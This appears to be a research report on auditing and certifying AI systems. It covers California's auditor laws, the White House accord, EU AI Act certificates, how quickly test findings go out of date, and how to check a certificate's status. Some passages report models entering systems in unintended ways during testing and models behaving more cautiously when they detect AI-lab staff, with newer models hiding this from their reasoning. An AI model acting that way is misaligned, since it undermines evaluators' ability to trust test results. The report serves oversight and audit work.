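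The agency must write criteria for designating IVOs, taking existing audit standards into account, and procedures for suspending or removing them. The law lists factors the agency must consider, including technical staff, freedom from the client's control and the handling of conflicts of interest. An IVO may accept payment from a client at market rates as long as it does not depend on the result. Each year the IVO must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any change to its funding or governance that affects its independence.

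The bill lets developers choose whether to use IVOs. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents it as a landmark in assessing AI risks. The main incentive to use an IVO is legal. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company had an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an alert for companies and their lawyers, suggests that courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor. The wording covers whether an audit took place, not what it found, so the person suing would presumably ask to see the report.

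On 18 September Newsom signed an executive order that requires the agency to publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than the law required. Mondaq gives two dates for the register to open, 1 May 2027 in the main text and 1 December 2027 in a list of deadlines, so auditors should check the order itself. Registration still becomes compulsory on 1 January 2029, more than a year after either date.

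The order also asked the agency, with national experts, to recommend by 16 November 2026 whether IVOs should work on site at frontier developers and whether they should verify the developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The recommendations were also to cover a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. These measures would go well beyond the two laws and make a voluntary status more like supervision.

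The Business Software Alliance, an industry association, opposed both bills. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it argued that a separate Californian regime would add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. The association's concern about duplication is reasonable, but SB 813 directs the agency to accept existing audits that meet its requirements as far as practicable. A SOC 2 report would not qualify automatically, and a company would still have to work out which requirements the report does not meet.

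Other governments are considering versions of the same idea. Virginia's law SB 384 directs state officials to study whether an IVO framework would be feasible and what effect it would have, DLA Piper reports, but it does not license or audit anyone. In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act and other bills to regulate frontier AI remain proposals. Supporters and critics still disagree about whether competing verification organisations would be strict with the companies that pay them.

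### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, although the White House's December statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI. The accord relies on auditors that the companies hire, whereas the government itself tests models in the voluntary review under the June order.

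Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, keep an internal team that checks the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. One aim is to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models did something similar during testing.

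The accord is not a law and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together.

The September text had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December after a meeting with the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" for a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, so a company could meet the December requirement to hire one by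 signing a contract.

Oddly, the companies need not have even their minimum internal standards until a month after they hire the auditor. That may be harmless if the auditor spends January planning, but it would be more of a problem if the auditor helped to write the standards and then judged the company against them.

The auditor's job also changed between the two texts. The September text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, called for an outside party to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection were "operating as intended". The December statement, as quoted by Reuters, refers to hiring an external auditor "to monitor model safety". Checking controls is ordinary audit work, but monitoring a model's safety might involve continuous testing, which would require different people with far more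 access. The contracts will determine which of these the auditors do, and neither text obliges the companies to publish the contracts or the auditors' reports.

Desai (2026), who heads the audit firm Schellman, objects in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, independent quality review and reports that clearly state their scope and limits.

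Schellman sells such audits, as the article discloses, and issued the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate held by Anthropic, one of the signatories. Strict rules on qualifications would probably favour established firms like hers over small testing groups. She is still right about the text, which requires only that the auditor or evaluator be independent and external. She also accepts that auditing experience does not by itself qualify anyone to assess a model's behaviour.

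### Certificates under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a formal system of certificates for *high-risk* AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first group consists of AI systems that are products needing third-party assessment under the existing product safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts, or that are safety components of such products. The second group consists of AI systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and some kinds of biometric identification.

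Article 44 of the EU AI Act limits certificates to five years for systems covered by Annex I and four years for those covered by Annex III. A *notified body*, which is a certification body designated by an EU country, issues the certificate. After reassessing the system, it can extend the certificate by up to the same maximum each time. It can also suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements. If the provider substantially modifies the system, it generally needs a new assessment even if its certificate has not expired.

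Most Annex III systems will never have such a certificate, because Article 43 lets their providers assess themselves. Only biometric systems may need a notified body. If the bank built a credit-scoring tool on Calder 3, it would normally do its own assessment and declare that the tool complied. Its customer-service assistant, which only answers questions, would probably not count as high-risk.

The EU has postponed these rules, which were originally due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, and Legal 500 reports that the EU has since revised the timetable. The final dates are those in the amended Act, not the proposal.

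Certificates under the AI Act cover AI systems, not the general-purpose models (the Act's term for foundation models) that many of those systems run on. Advertising that describes a foundation model as "certified under the AI Act" is therefore incorrect.

### What the EU asks of foundation models

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has placed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. The heaviest apply to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, a maximum far above the Illinois penalty.

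Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

The Code's chapter on safety and security asks signatories to write a *model report* for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer must describe the model, its evaluations and safeguards, and its reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early, for example with a public call, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for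 the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator is sensible while such evaluators are scarce, but a developer has some influence over how hard it looks and what terms it offers. The developer must justify using either exception in the model report, so the AI Office can at least question its reasons.

A model report has no expiry date. The developer must update it when there are reasonable grounds to think that the report's argument for acceptable risk no longer holds. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the update before releasing the changed version. For its most capable models, the developer must also send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. This probably suits foundation models better than a four-year certificate would,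 because a new version triggers a new assessment before customers get it.

The AI Office receives the full report but does not certify the model. Outsiders see much less, because the Code calls for a published summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A bank in Frankfurt may therefore learn more about a developer's practices from the redacted Illinois audit than from the developer's report to the AI Office.

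| Rule | Object | Who assesses | How often | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A large developer's compliance with the section on its safety framework | A third party that the developer chooses and pays | Every year from 2028 | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days of the developer receiving it |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | The state registers auditors but does not test their competence first | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029, with a yearly fee | The register, but not the audit reports |
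| California SB 813 | Auditors who want designation as an IVO | The Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by 1 May 2027; each IVO then reports yearly | The criteria; IVO reports go to the agency and the legislature |
| Virginia SB 384 | The feasibility of an IVO scheme | State officials | A study, with no audits | Nothing about any developer |
| White House accord | Six companies' internal controls | An outside auditor or evaluator that each company hires | Hiring due by 31 December 2026; no date for finished work | No promise to publish |
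| EU AI Act, Article 44 | High-risk AI systems, where a notified body is involved | The notified body | Renewal after at most five years (Annex I) or four (Annex III) | For many Annex III systems, an entry in an EU database |
| EU Code of Practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer, plus independent evaluators with two exceptions | Before release, then updates at least every six months for the most capable models | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce the risk |

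## How long a test result or audit finding stays true

The certificates, reports and legal audits described so far run on intervals from three months to five years. These intervals seem to be based more on custom and cost than on any measurement of how long the evidence stays valid. A test result, like a SOC 2 opinion, stays true as a statement about the past. But a bank uses it to predict what the model will do today, and that prediction becomes less reliable whenever something relevant changes.

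### What puts a finding out of date

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) of the Technical University of Munich measured how quickly this can happen. Facchini asked language models to act as a venture investor and decide how much to invest in a start-up. Within each test, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied, so a consistent difference in the amount invested revealed a bias. Facchini ran the tests in September 2025, a year later, and five weeks after that, making 248,400 requests in all. By the second round, the providers had retired two of the four original models, and a third was no longer on the hosting service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name.

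The most obvious reason for a finding to lapse is that a new model replaces the one tested. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The old name still works, but customers who use it get answers from a different model. Facchini had tested 3.7 on 14 September, so the result described what customers got under that name for only 24 more days. In October, 3.8 favoured founders from elite universities more strongly than 3.7 had (a Cohen's d of 0.61 against 0.41, where 0.2 counts as a small effect), although Facchini did not formally test the difference.

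In a successor model, a problem can also shift to something the old test does not measure. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the founders it funded from elite universities about €30,000 more than the others it funded. For DeepSeek-V4 the gap was about €9,000, but the gap in how often the two groups were funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points in favor of elite-university founders. An auditor who measured only the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk.

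The developer can also change the safeguards or tools around a model without changing the model itself. Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights, according to provider documents that Facchini collected. Tests of what the bare model can do, such as AISI's cyber tests with safeguards off, would still have been valid after that change, but tests of what the public version refuses to do would have needed repeating.

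Some changes have no announced cause. Facchini sent identical prompts to GPT-4.1 in both years, under the same dated model name. The model's preference for elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and its preference for French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. Together, the nine effects that Facchini measured changed by more than chance would explain, but no single change passed the strictest test. The 2025 records also do not show which model answered. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, so an unannounced change is plausible.

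An unchanged model can become more capable in practice as people learn how to use it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in the Zero Energy range, for example, but it might succeed with a larger budget or a better prompt, without any change by OpenAI. It is hard to tell how fast this happens, because most evidence compares different models instead of following one frozen model over time. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 10 to about 25 per cent during 2025, largely without bigger training runs. Much of that gain came from new training methods, so it is only indirect evidence about the undiscovered abilities of a model already on sale.

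New attacks can defeat safeguards that have not changed. After AISI published its automated attack technique in February 2026, a January report that specialists had failed to get past a model's filters would have lost much of its value, even if the filters were identical. Security audits can age in the same way. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that by 4 December 2026 American security agencies and companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The details were still unclear that day. In spring, a SOC 2 auditor may have found that Calder Models encrypted its data as its policy required. That finding would remain correct, although the encryption protected less than everyone thought.

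Finally, a test or standard can become outdated as models improve. METR rates a model by finding tasks that it can do and harder ones that it cannot, then noting how long those tasks take skilled people. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that even its newly enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models failed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest. METR estimated 12 hours for it, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. If a standard had set its limit at 24 hours, nobody could have told from this estimate whether Opus 4.6 was above or below it.

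Detection methods also go out of date. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found in August 2026 that models behave slightly differently depending on whom they think they are talking to, and tend to be more cautious with employees of AI labs. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the reasoning of newer models no longer shows this. An evaluator who relied on reading the reasoning in 2025 would now need a different method.

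### Fixed dates, triggers and continuous monitoring

An issuer can set a finding to expire on a fixed date, after a particular event, or when continuous monitoring shows that the system has changed.

A fixed expiry date is the simplest limit on how long a result stays valid. Anyone can read it, the holder can budget for the next assessment, and nobody has to agree on what has changed. It also forces a reassessment that can catch unreported changes, though rather late. New York City uses a fixed period for AI hiring tools, accepting a bias audit as evidence for up to a year. But the date is not tied to changes in the system. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025 as an annual publication. Bengio and colleagues, who helped to produce it, issued an early update in October because one report a year could not keep up with developments.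 They could publish early because they were following the field closely. A certificate with only a fixed date stays valid until that date, even if the system changes sooner.

A trigger is an event, such as a new model version, that suspends or ends the finding. The specimen certificate, AIUC-1 and the EU AI Act each have several. A trigger works only if somebody who knows about the event reports it. The model's provider always knows, but the customer and the auditor may not.

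Facchini read the public documents of five model providers and one hosting company. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same or that customers would be told before it changed. Notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and the provider can edit the documentation that contains them. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months for their generally available models but gave three in the cases that Facchini could check. For example, OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason for the short notice in this case. Large customers may have negotiated better terms in private.

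Three months is probably enough time to arrange a test of the replacement model. But Together AI, the hosting company, promises only three days' notice before it redirects requests to another model, which is too short for an outside assessor to do much.

In continuous monitoring, software constantly tests the system or checks its settings and raises an alarm when something changes. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), this finds problems as they arise, and staff spend less time answering auditors' requests because the software supplies the evidence. However, a company must build and maintain the monitoring, and internal audit teams often lack the skills to do this. The method suits questions a program can answer, such as whether a filter is switched on. It is much less useful for finding out whether executives would delay a profitable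 release.

Monitoring also tends to find the problems somebody designed it to find. Steinhardt told Krywko that sampling real conversations for people to review "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, sees more value in sampling, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Both points seem right, so a company would need deliberate tests as well as samples of ordinary use.

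People can also do some of the monitoring. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Mowshowitz reports that by early December OpenAI had announced it would also allow some form of embedded evaluators. An embedded evaluator could learn of a planned change before it happened, whereas an outside auditor might learn of it afterwards from a changelog.

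### Matching the interval to the speed of change

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine each part of a company as often as that part changes. The table lists their three schedules, with an invented example of each at Calder Models.

| What the finding concerns | How auditors would keep it current | Example at Calder Models |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, the procedure for approving releases, incident response, general security | A deep assessment every year or six months | Whether the manager who can stop a release has ever done so |
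| Training runs, releases, further training after the main run, serious incidents | A review after each event | Whether Calder 3.2 went through the approval procedure before its launch |
| The model's behaviour through the public interface, its settings, gradual drift, patterns of use | Automated monitoring all the time | Whether the misuse filter is still on and refuses the same requests as in June |

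Besides the speed of change, Brundage and colleagues would consider how much a change could affect the risk, how uncertain the evidence is and how much assurance the reader wants. A lead auditor would combine the results, because a series of reassuring monitoring reports could otherwise distract readers from a bad annual assessment.

They also want every certificate to state its *validity conditions*, the facts that must stay the same for the finding to hold. These might be the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. The certificate should also give clear criteria for which changes require a new evaluation.

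The issuer would then keep a current record of those conditions and, if one failed, automatically flag or downgrade the certificate until somebody had reviewed the change. Brundage and colleagues call this "live certification". They suggest a short validity period as another way to get a similar result. Suppose Calder Models gives Calder 3 a web browser on 10 August. The specimen certificate becomes void that day, although the bank's copy looks the same. Under live certification, Northmere, its fictional issuer, would mark the certificate as under review that day. If the audit had also covered the company's governance, that part could remain in force.

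Brundage and colleagues point out that an aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. Aviation authorities can inspect the organisation and ground it, but an AI certifier depends largely on companies to report their own changes. An honest company would therefore lose its certificate for a few weeks, while a less careful one that reported nothing would keep its certificate. Automated checks of the public interface would reduce this problem, but they could not detect a change inside the company.

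Too much downgrading would also be a mistake, because buyers would soon ignore a certificate that was under review for half the year. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against over-reacting.

### What counts as a material change

All of this depends on knowing which changes matter. Brundage and colleagues concede that there is "not yet consensus on what should trigger re-certification". They contrast this with financial auditing, which has thresholds for how large an error must be to matter. The effects of an AI update can also be subtle or appear gradually.

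In November 2026 Facchini suggested three triggers for a new audit: a notice that the provider will retire the model, an announcement that it will redirect requests, and a changed *fingerprint*, a code identifying the server set-up behind a response. A customer can observe each of these without judging how serious it is. These triggers would have prompted a new audit when Google switched to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

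It would also miss some changes and exaggerate others. A new safety filter on an unchanged model, like the one on Fable 5, involves neither retirement nor redirection. A routine infrastructure update might change the fingerprint without affecting anything the audit measured. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, while the model name in its responses stayed the same. Facchini repeated the test only once, so the rise could be noise, but if it was real, a customer who watched for announcements would not have known about it.

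AIUC-1's 10 per cent rule is based on shifts in test results, so it tracks the behaviour that matters directly. But results vary even when nothing has changed. During a single run, GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for elite founders rose from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second, which Facchini attributes to the model's instability. That shift would have triggered a new assessment under a 10 per cent rule. Anyone who uses such a rule first has to repeat the test several times on an unchanged system and set the threshold above the ordinary variation.

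The criterion in the EU's Code of Practice, whether the developer's safety argument still holds, is the most sensible of the three, but the developer decides whether it is met. A workable definition would probably combine all three by listing events that always count, setting a measured threshold for everything else, and requiring the developer to report anything that undermines its argument.

### How much of a term a certificate covers

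A simple calculation illustrates the downside of a long certificate term, though it does not estimate the life of any real certificate.

Suppose that material changes to Calder 3 arrive at random, one every two months on average, and that the first change makes the certificate wrong for the rest of its term. Write λ for the rate of change, here 0.5 a month. The chance that no change has arrived by *t* months after issue is e^(−λt). The average of this chance over a term of *T* months is the share of the term for which the certificate still describes the system:

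(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

For a three-month term, λT is 1.5, and the formula gives (1 − 0.223) / 1.5, or 52 per cent. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for something that changes once every five years on average, as a company's approval procedure might.

| Term | Share of the term, if a change comes every 2 months | Average time before the first change or the expiry date | Share of the term, if a change comes every 5 years |
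|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 52% | 1.6 months | 98% |
| 12 months | 17% | 2.0 months | 91% |
| 36 months | 6% | 2.0 months | 75% |

If a product changes every two months, extending its certificate's term from 12 to 36 months adds almost nothing to the time for which the certificate is accurate, but adds two years in which a reader may rely on a description that no longer fits. That rate is plausible for a product that always uses its supplier's newest model. Anthropic released models in six different months between February and November 2025, and those months were 1.8 months apart on average.

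The assumptions fail in several ways:

- Developers choose their release dates, so changes do not arrive at random. If they came exactly every two months and the certificate began at a random point between them, the first change would come after one month on average. The certificate would then describe the system for 33 per cent of a three-month term and 8 per cent of a 12-month term. An assessor who started just after a release would do better.
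- A change rarely spoils the whole certificate. A new image tool might leave the finding about English text requests untouched, and a new version may be safer than the old one.
- Nobody has agreed what "material" means, so the rate is a guess. If only one in five of these changes mattered, a 12-month certificate would describe the system for 58 per cent of its term.
- The formula assumes that the certificate is accurate on the day of issue. The specimen's testing ended on 26 June, and a change could have come before anyone signed it.
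- The calculation leaves out retesting. If Northmere retested Calder 3 after each change, took two weeks over it and met no further change meanwhile, the finding would be current about 80 per cent of the time, whatever expiry date was on the certificate.

### How fast the tests fall behind

The calculation above covers changes to one system. Tests and standards are also affected by the growing capabilities of each new generation of models. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

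A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of 2^(T/3.6) over *T* months. If the trend held, it would grow roughly 1.8 times in a quarter, 10 times in a year and 1,000 times in three years.

These figures compare new models with older ones. Calder 3 does not become ten times more capable in a year, so the trend does not put its test results out of date. But the trend can make the criteria for testing new models outdated. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might approve Calder Models' method of testing new releases in 2026, and by the end of the three-year cycle the company could be applying the same method to models with a time horizon a thousand times longer. The thousandfold figure is only illustrative. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, and a thousand times that is nearly 14 years of full-time work. METR could not time people on tasks that long,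 so its own method would fail long before models reached that point.

The doubling time itself seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although the horizons of individual models were much less certain. Even so, a doubling time 10 per cent longer or shorter would change the thousandfold growth over three years to about 550-fold or 2,200-fold.

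The meaning of a longer time horizon is less clear. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a tenfold increase does not represent a fixed gain in difficulty. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in real work. Naam cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

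Even if the real doubling time were a full year, models' time horizons would still be eight times as long after three years. Models also improve fastest on tasks whose results a computer can check, and the dangerous uses that certificates often cover, such as breaking into a network, tend to be tasks of this kind. OpenAI's models went from never solving Zero Energy to solving it reliably within a few months.

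### The case for longer periods

Cost is the first obstacle to limiting every certificate to a month, as the figures so far might suggest. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so even a quarterly cycle would cost a developer at least $4 million a year for each subject. Large developers could afford that, but a start-up probably could not.

Deep audits also take time. If an AAL-2 audit took three months and material changes arrived every two months on average, as in the illustration, the chance of finishing before the first change would be only 22 per cent. The developer could keep a frozen copy of the model for the auditors, but customers might be using a different version by the time the report appeared. A faster audit would have to be shallower, and a thorough account of an older system may be more useful to readers than a superficial check of the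 current one.

There are also too few people to do the work. METR warns on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that limited capacity may delay its results for a new model or make it skip the model entirely. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, or nobody can audit that role. AI has not yet filled the gap. METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If regulators required monthly audits of everything, the same few specialists would spend their time repeating routine checks.

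Some subjects also change slowly enough for a yearly audit. A company rarely changes its approval procedure or its board from one quarter to the next, and an auditor may need a year of decisions to judge whether managers follow the rules when money is at stake. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* treats annual audits as the professional baseline for high-risk areas. It also warns that findings in frontier AI can become outdated long before internal auditors can recheck them, and recommends more frequent audits of the most dynamic risks in addition to the yearly one. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar approach for outside auditors.

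Broad findings last longer than precise ones. In all 16 of Facchini's runs on the original pitch, over 13 months and with models from five providers, founders from elite universities got more money. The measured size of the preference changed, but the finding that these models favour elite founders stayed true. Facchini therefore suggests auditing a whole class of models, since a shared property can survive the replacement of any one of them.

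That result concerns a fault, whereas most certificates report that an assessor found none. Better prompting and new attacks can overturn a finding that a model is safe, but not a finding that somebody made it do harm. A buyer therefore has better reason to rely on a year-old warning than on a year-old pass, unless there is evidence that the developer has repaired the fault, in which case the warning needs updating.

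## Checking a certificate at its verification address

A certificate looks the same after its issuer withdraws it, so a buyer has to check its current status with someone who keeps track of it. Most certificates include a verification address for this, often as a QR code. But whoever made the document chose that address, so a forger can add a QR code that leads to a fake verification page.

### The check, step by step

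Suppose that Northmere, the fictional issuer of the specimen certificate, also issued Calder Models' ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which runs from 10 June 2026 to 9 June 2029. A salesman has emailed the bank a PDF of it. The bank can check it in six steps:

1. Find Northmere's website without using anything printed on the certificate. The safest route is through the accreditation body, which keeps a list of the certifiers it has approved.
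2. Look up the certificate number in Northmere's directory, then search for Calder Models by name. A forger can copy a genuine number from another company's certificate, so a number that exists is not enough.
3. Compare the directory entry with the PDF: the holder's legal name, the standard and its year, the scope and the dates. The holder should be the company that runs the service the bank is buying, not a sister company with a similar name.
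4. Read the status. A suspended certificate is not a weaker kind of valid certificate. Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* states that a client's certificate is invalid during a suspension, and that the firm's directory shows the suspension.
5. Ask the accreditation body, or consult its list, to confirm that it accredits Northmere for ISO/IEC 42001 in particular.
6. Record the result and the date, and repeat the check before renewing the contract.

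Small differences do not prove a forgery. BSI gives 12 June 2014 as the start date of FTI Technology's certificate to ISO/IEC 27001:2022, a version of the standard published eight years later. The start date is presumably when the company was first certified, while the expiry date of June 2029 belongs to the current certification cycle. The certifier can explain a mismatch like this by email.

A certifier's own account of its accreditation may be out of date. Schellman's policy page lists five standards for which ANAB accredits it, not including ISO/IEC 42001, but a banner on its *ISO Certificate Directory* said it was the first firm ANAB had accredited for that standard. A buyer who read only the policy would wrongly conclude that Anthropic's certificate was unaccredited, so the fifth step is to check with the accreditation body.

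A buyer can write to a certifier that has no searchable directory. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for certifiers, requires them to give information about a certificate on request. German certifiers must first establish that the person asking has a legitimate interest, according to *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, a notice from DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body. The certifier and its client may agree that anyone who knows the certificate number has such an interest.

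### Where the status is kept

The certifier's directory is the best source because the certifier decides whether to suspend or withdraw a certificate, and the international database, CertSearch, receives that decision later. According to *IAF CertSearch API* (Johnston, 2025), CertSearch held more than 3.2 million certificates, including suspended and withdrawn ones, from over 2,400 certification bodies in September 2025. Johnston runs Quality Trade, which operates the database.

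The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), the association of accreditation bodies that created CertSearch, made uploads to the database compulsory from 26 October 2024. *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* (Johnston, 2025) reported that certifiers added more than 1.4 million certificates during the 12-month transition, more than doubling the total to about 2.55 million.

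The IAF (2023) rules require certifiers to upload each certificate's number, standard, scope, dates and status (active, suspended or withdrawn), along with the holder's name and address. Certifiers must update the data at least once a month and correct errors within two weeks. If Northmere withdrew Calder Models' certificate on 2 September, the day after its monthly upload, CertSearch could show the certificate as active until 1 October. A certifier can avoid this delay by linking its own database to CertSearch. CertSearch also shows when each certifier last updated or confirmed its data, so the bank can see how old the status might be.

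A withdrawn certificate stays in CertSearch for at least three years, which helps the bank distinguish it from one that never existed. But a search can also fail to find a genuine certificate. According to IAF CertSearch, the database covers only accredited certificates for management systems, so it would not include the specimen certificate for Calder 3, an AIUC-1 certificate or a UL 3115 certificate. A certifier may also have an approved exemption, in which case CertSearch marks the certifier "non-participating", or may hide an entry for reasons such as national security.

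Germany is a large exception because its accreditation body, DAkkS, does not hold certifiers to IAF's upload rule and warns them that publishing data on CertSearch without the client's consent may be unlawful. DAkkS rates ISO/IEC 42001 certificates as particularly sensitive. UKAS, the British accreditation body, told its certifiers that they had to follow the rule. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate missing from CertSearch should therefore worry a buyer more if it carries the UKAS mark rather than the DAkkS mark.

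The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, runs a different kind of register called STAR, which shows what cloud and AI suppliers do about security. Listing is voluntary. The Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* distinguishes Level 1, in which a company answers a questionnaire about itself, from Level 2, which requires an outside audit. A company can also display outside certificates, but each is "issued and maintained by its own governing body", so a buyer still has to check its current status with the issuer.

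Since 30 June 2026, companies listed in STAR that hold an AIUC-1 certificate can request an AIUC-1 mark on their entry, according to Cloud Security Alliance (2026). The announcement sets no deadline for removing the mark if AIUC withdraws the certificate. The alliance is a technical contributor to AIUC-1, so it has some stake in the standard's success. A missing mark is weak evidence that a company has no certificate, since Pellow, the fictional agent company, could hold a current one without ever having joined STAR.

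| Place | Who enters the data | Is listing compulsory? | How soon a withdrawal appears | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier's directory | The certifier | The certifier must answer requests, but need not run an online directory | When the certifier updates it | Often the holder, number, standard, scope, dates and status |
| Accreditation body's list | The accreditation body | For accredited certifiers, not for their clients | When the body updates it | Which certifiers it accredits, and for which standards |
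| CertSearch | Certifiers, plus accreditation bodies for the certifiers' own status | Yes under IAF's rules, with exemptions; DAkkS does not enforce it | Up to a month, or sooner with an automatic link | The details of a certificate whose holder or number the user already knows |
| STAR | The listed company, through the Cloud Security Alliance | No | No published deadline for outside certificates | Levels, marks, dates and some questionnaires |
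| Company trust centre | The certificate holder | No | When the holder chooses | Whatever the holder publishes |

CertSearch allows only a few free checks a day and charges for alerts about changes in a certificate's status. A bank with hundreds of suppliers would probably find the subscription worthwhile, while a small firm that buys one AI service can set a calendar reminder to recheck the certificate.

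### Who runs CertSearch now

IAF stopped operating on 1 January 2026. According to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, a new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), took over its work and that of ILAC, the equivalent association for laboratory accreditation.

CertSearch was also meant to move. In October 2025 IAF's members agreed "in principle" to transfer ownership by the end of the year, according to an IAF resolution (2025). Global ACI's *Approved Resolutions* (2025) accepted the plan but added "or later if necessary". Both resolutions depended on a contract with Quality Trade, and there appears to be no public confirmation that the transfer is complete. On 1 December 2026 Global ACI's website linked to CertSearch at an address that still bore IAF's name. Global ACI evidently supports the database, but an outsider cannot easily tell who owns it. That uncertainty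 would matter most to a company whose certifier refused to correct a wrong entry.

The upload rule is still in place although IAF no longer exists. In May 2026 IAF CertSearch still asked certifiers for monthly updates on its help page *Mandatory Document MD Compliance*. Global ACI has kept IAF's rules in force for peer evaluations, in which accreditation bodies assess one another, until it adopts its own. Global ACI (2026) announced in September that DAkkS had joined as a full member, so evaluators might in future challenge DAkkS's refusal to enforce uploads.

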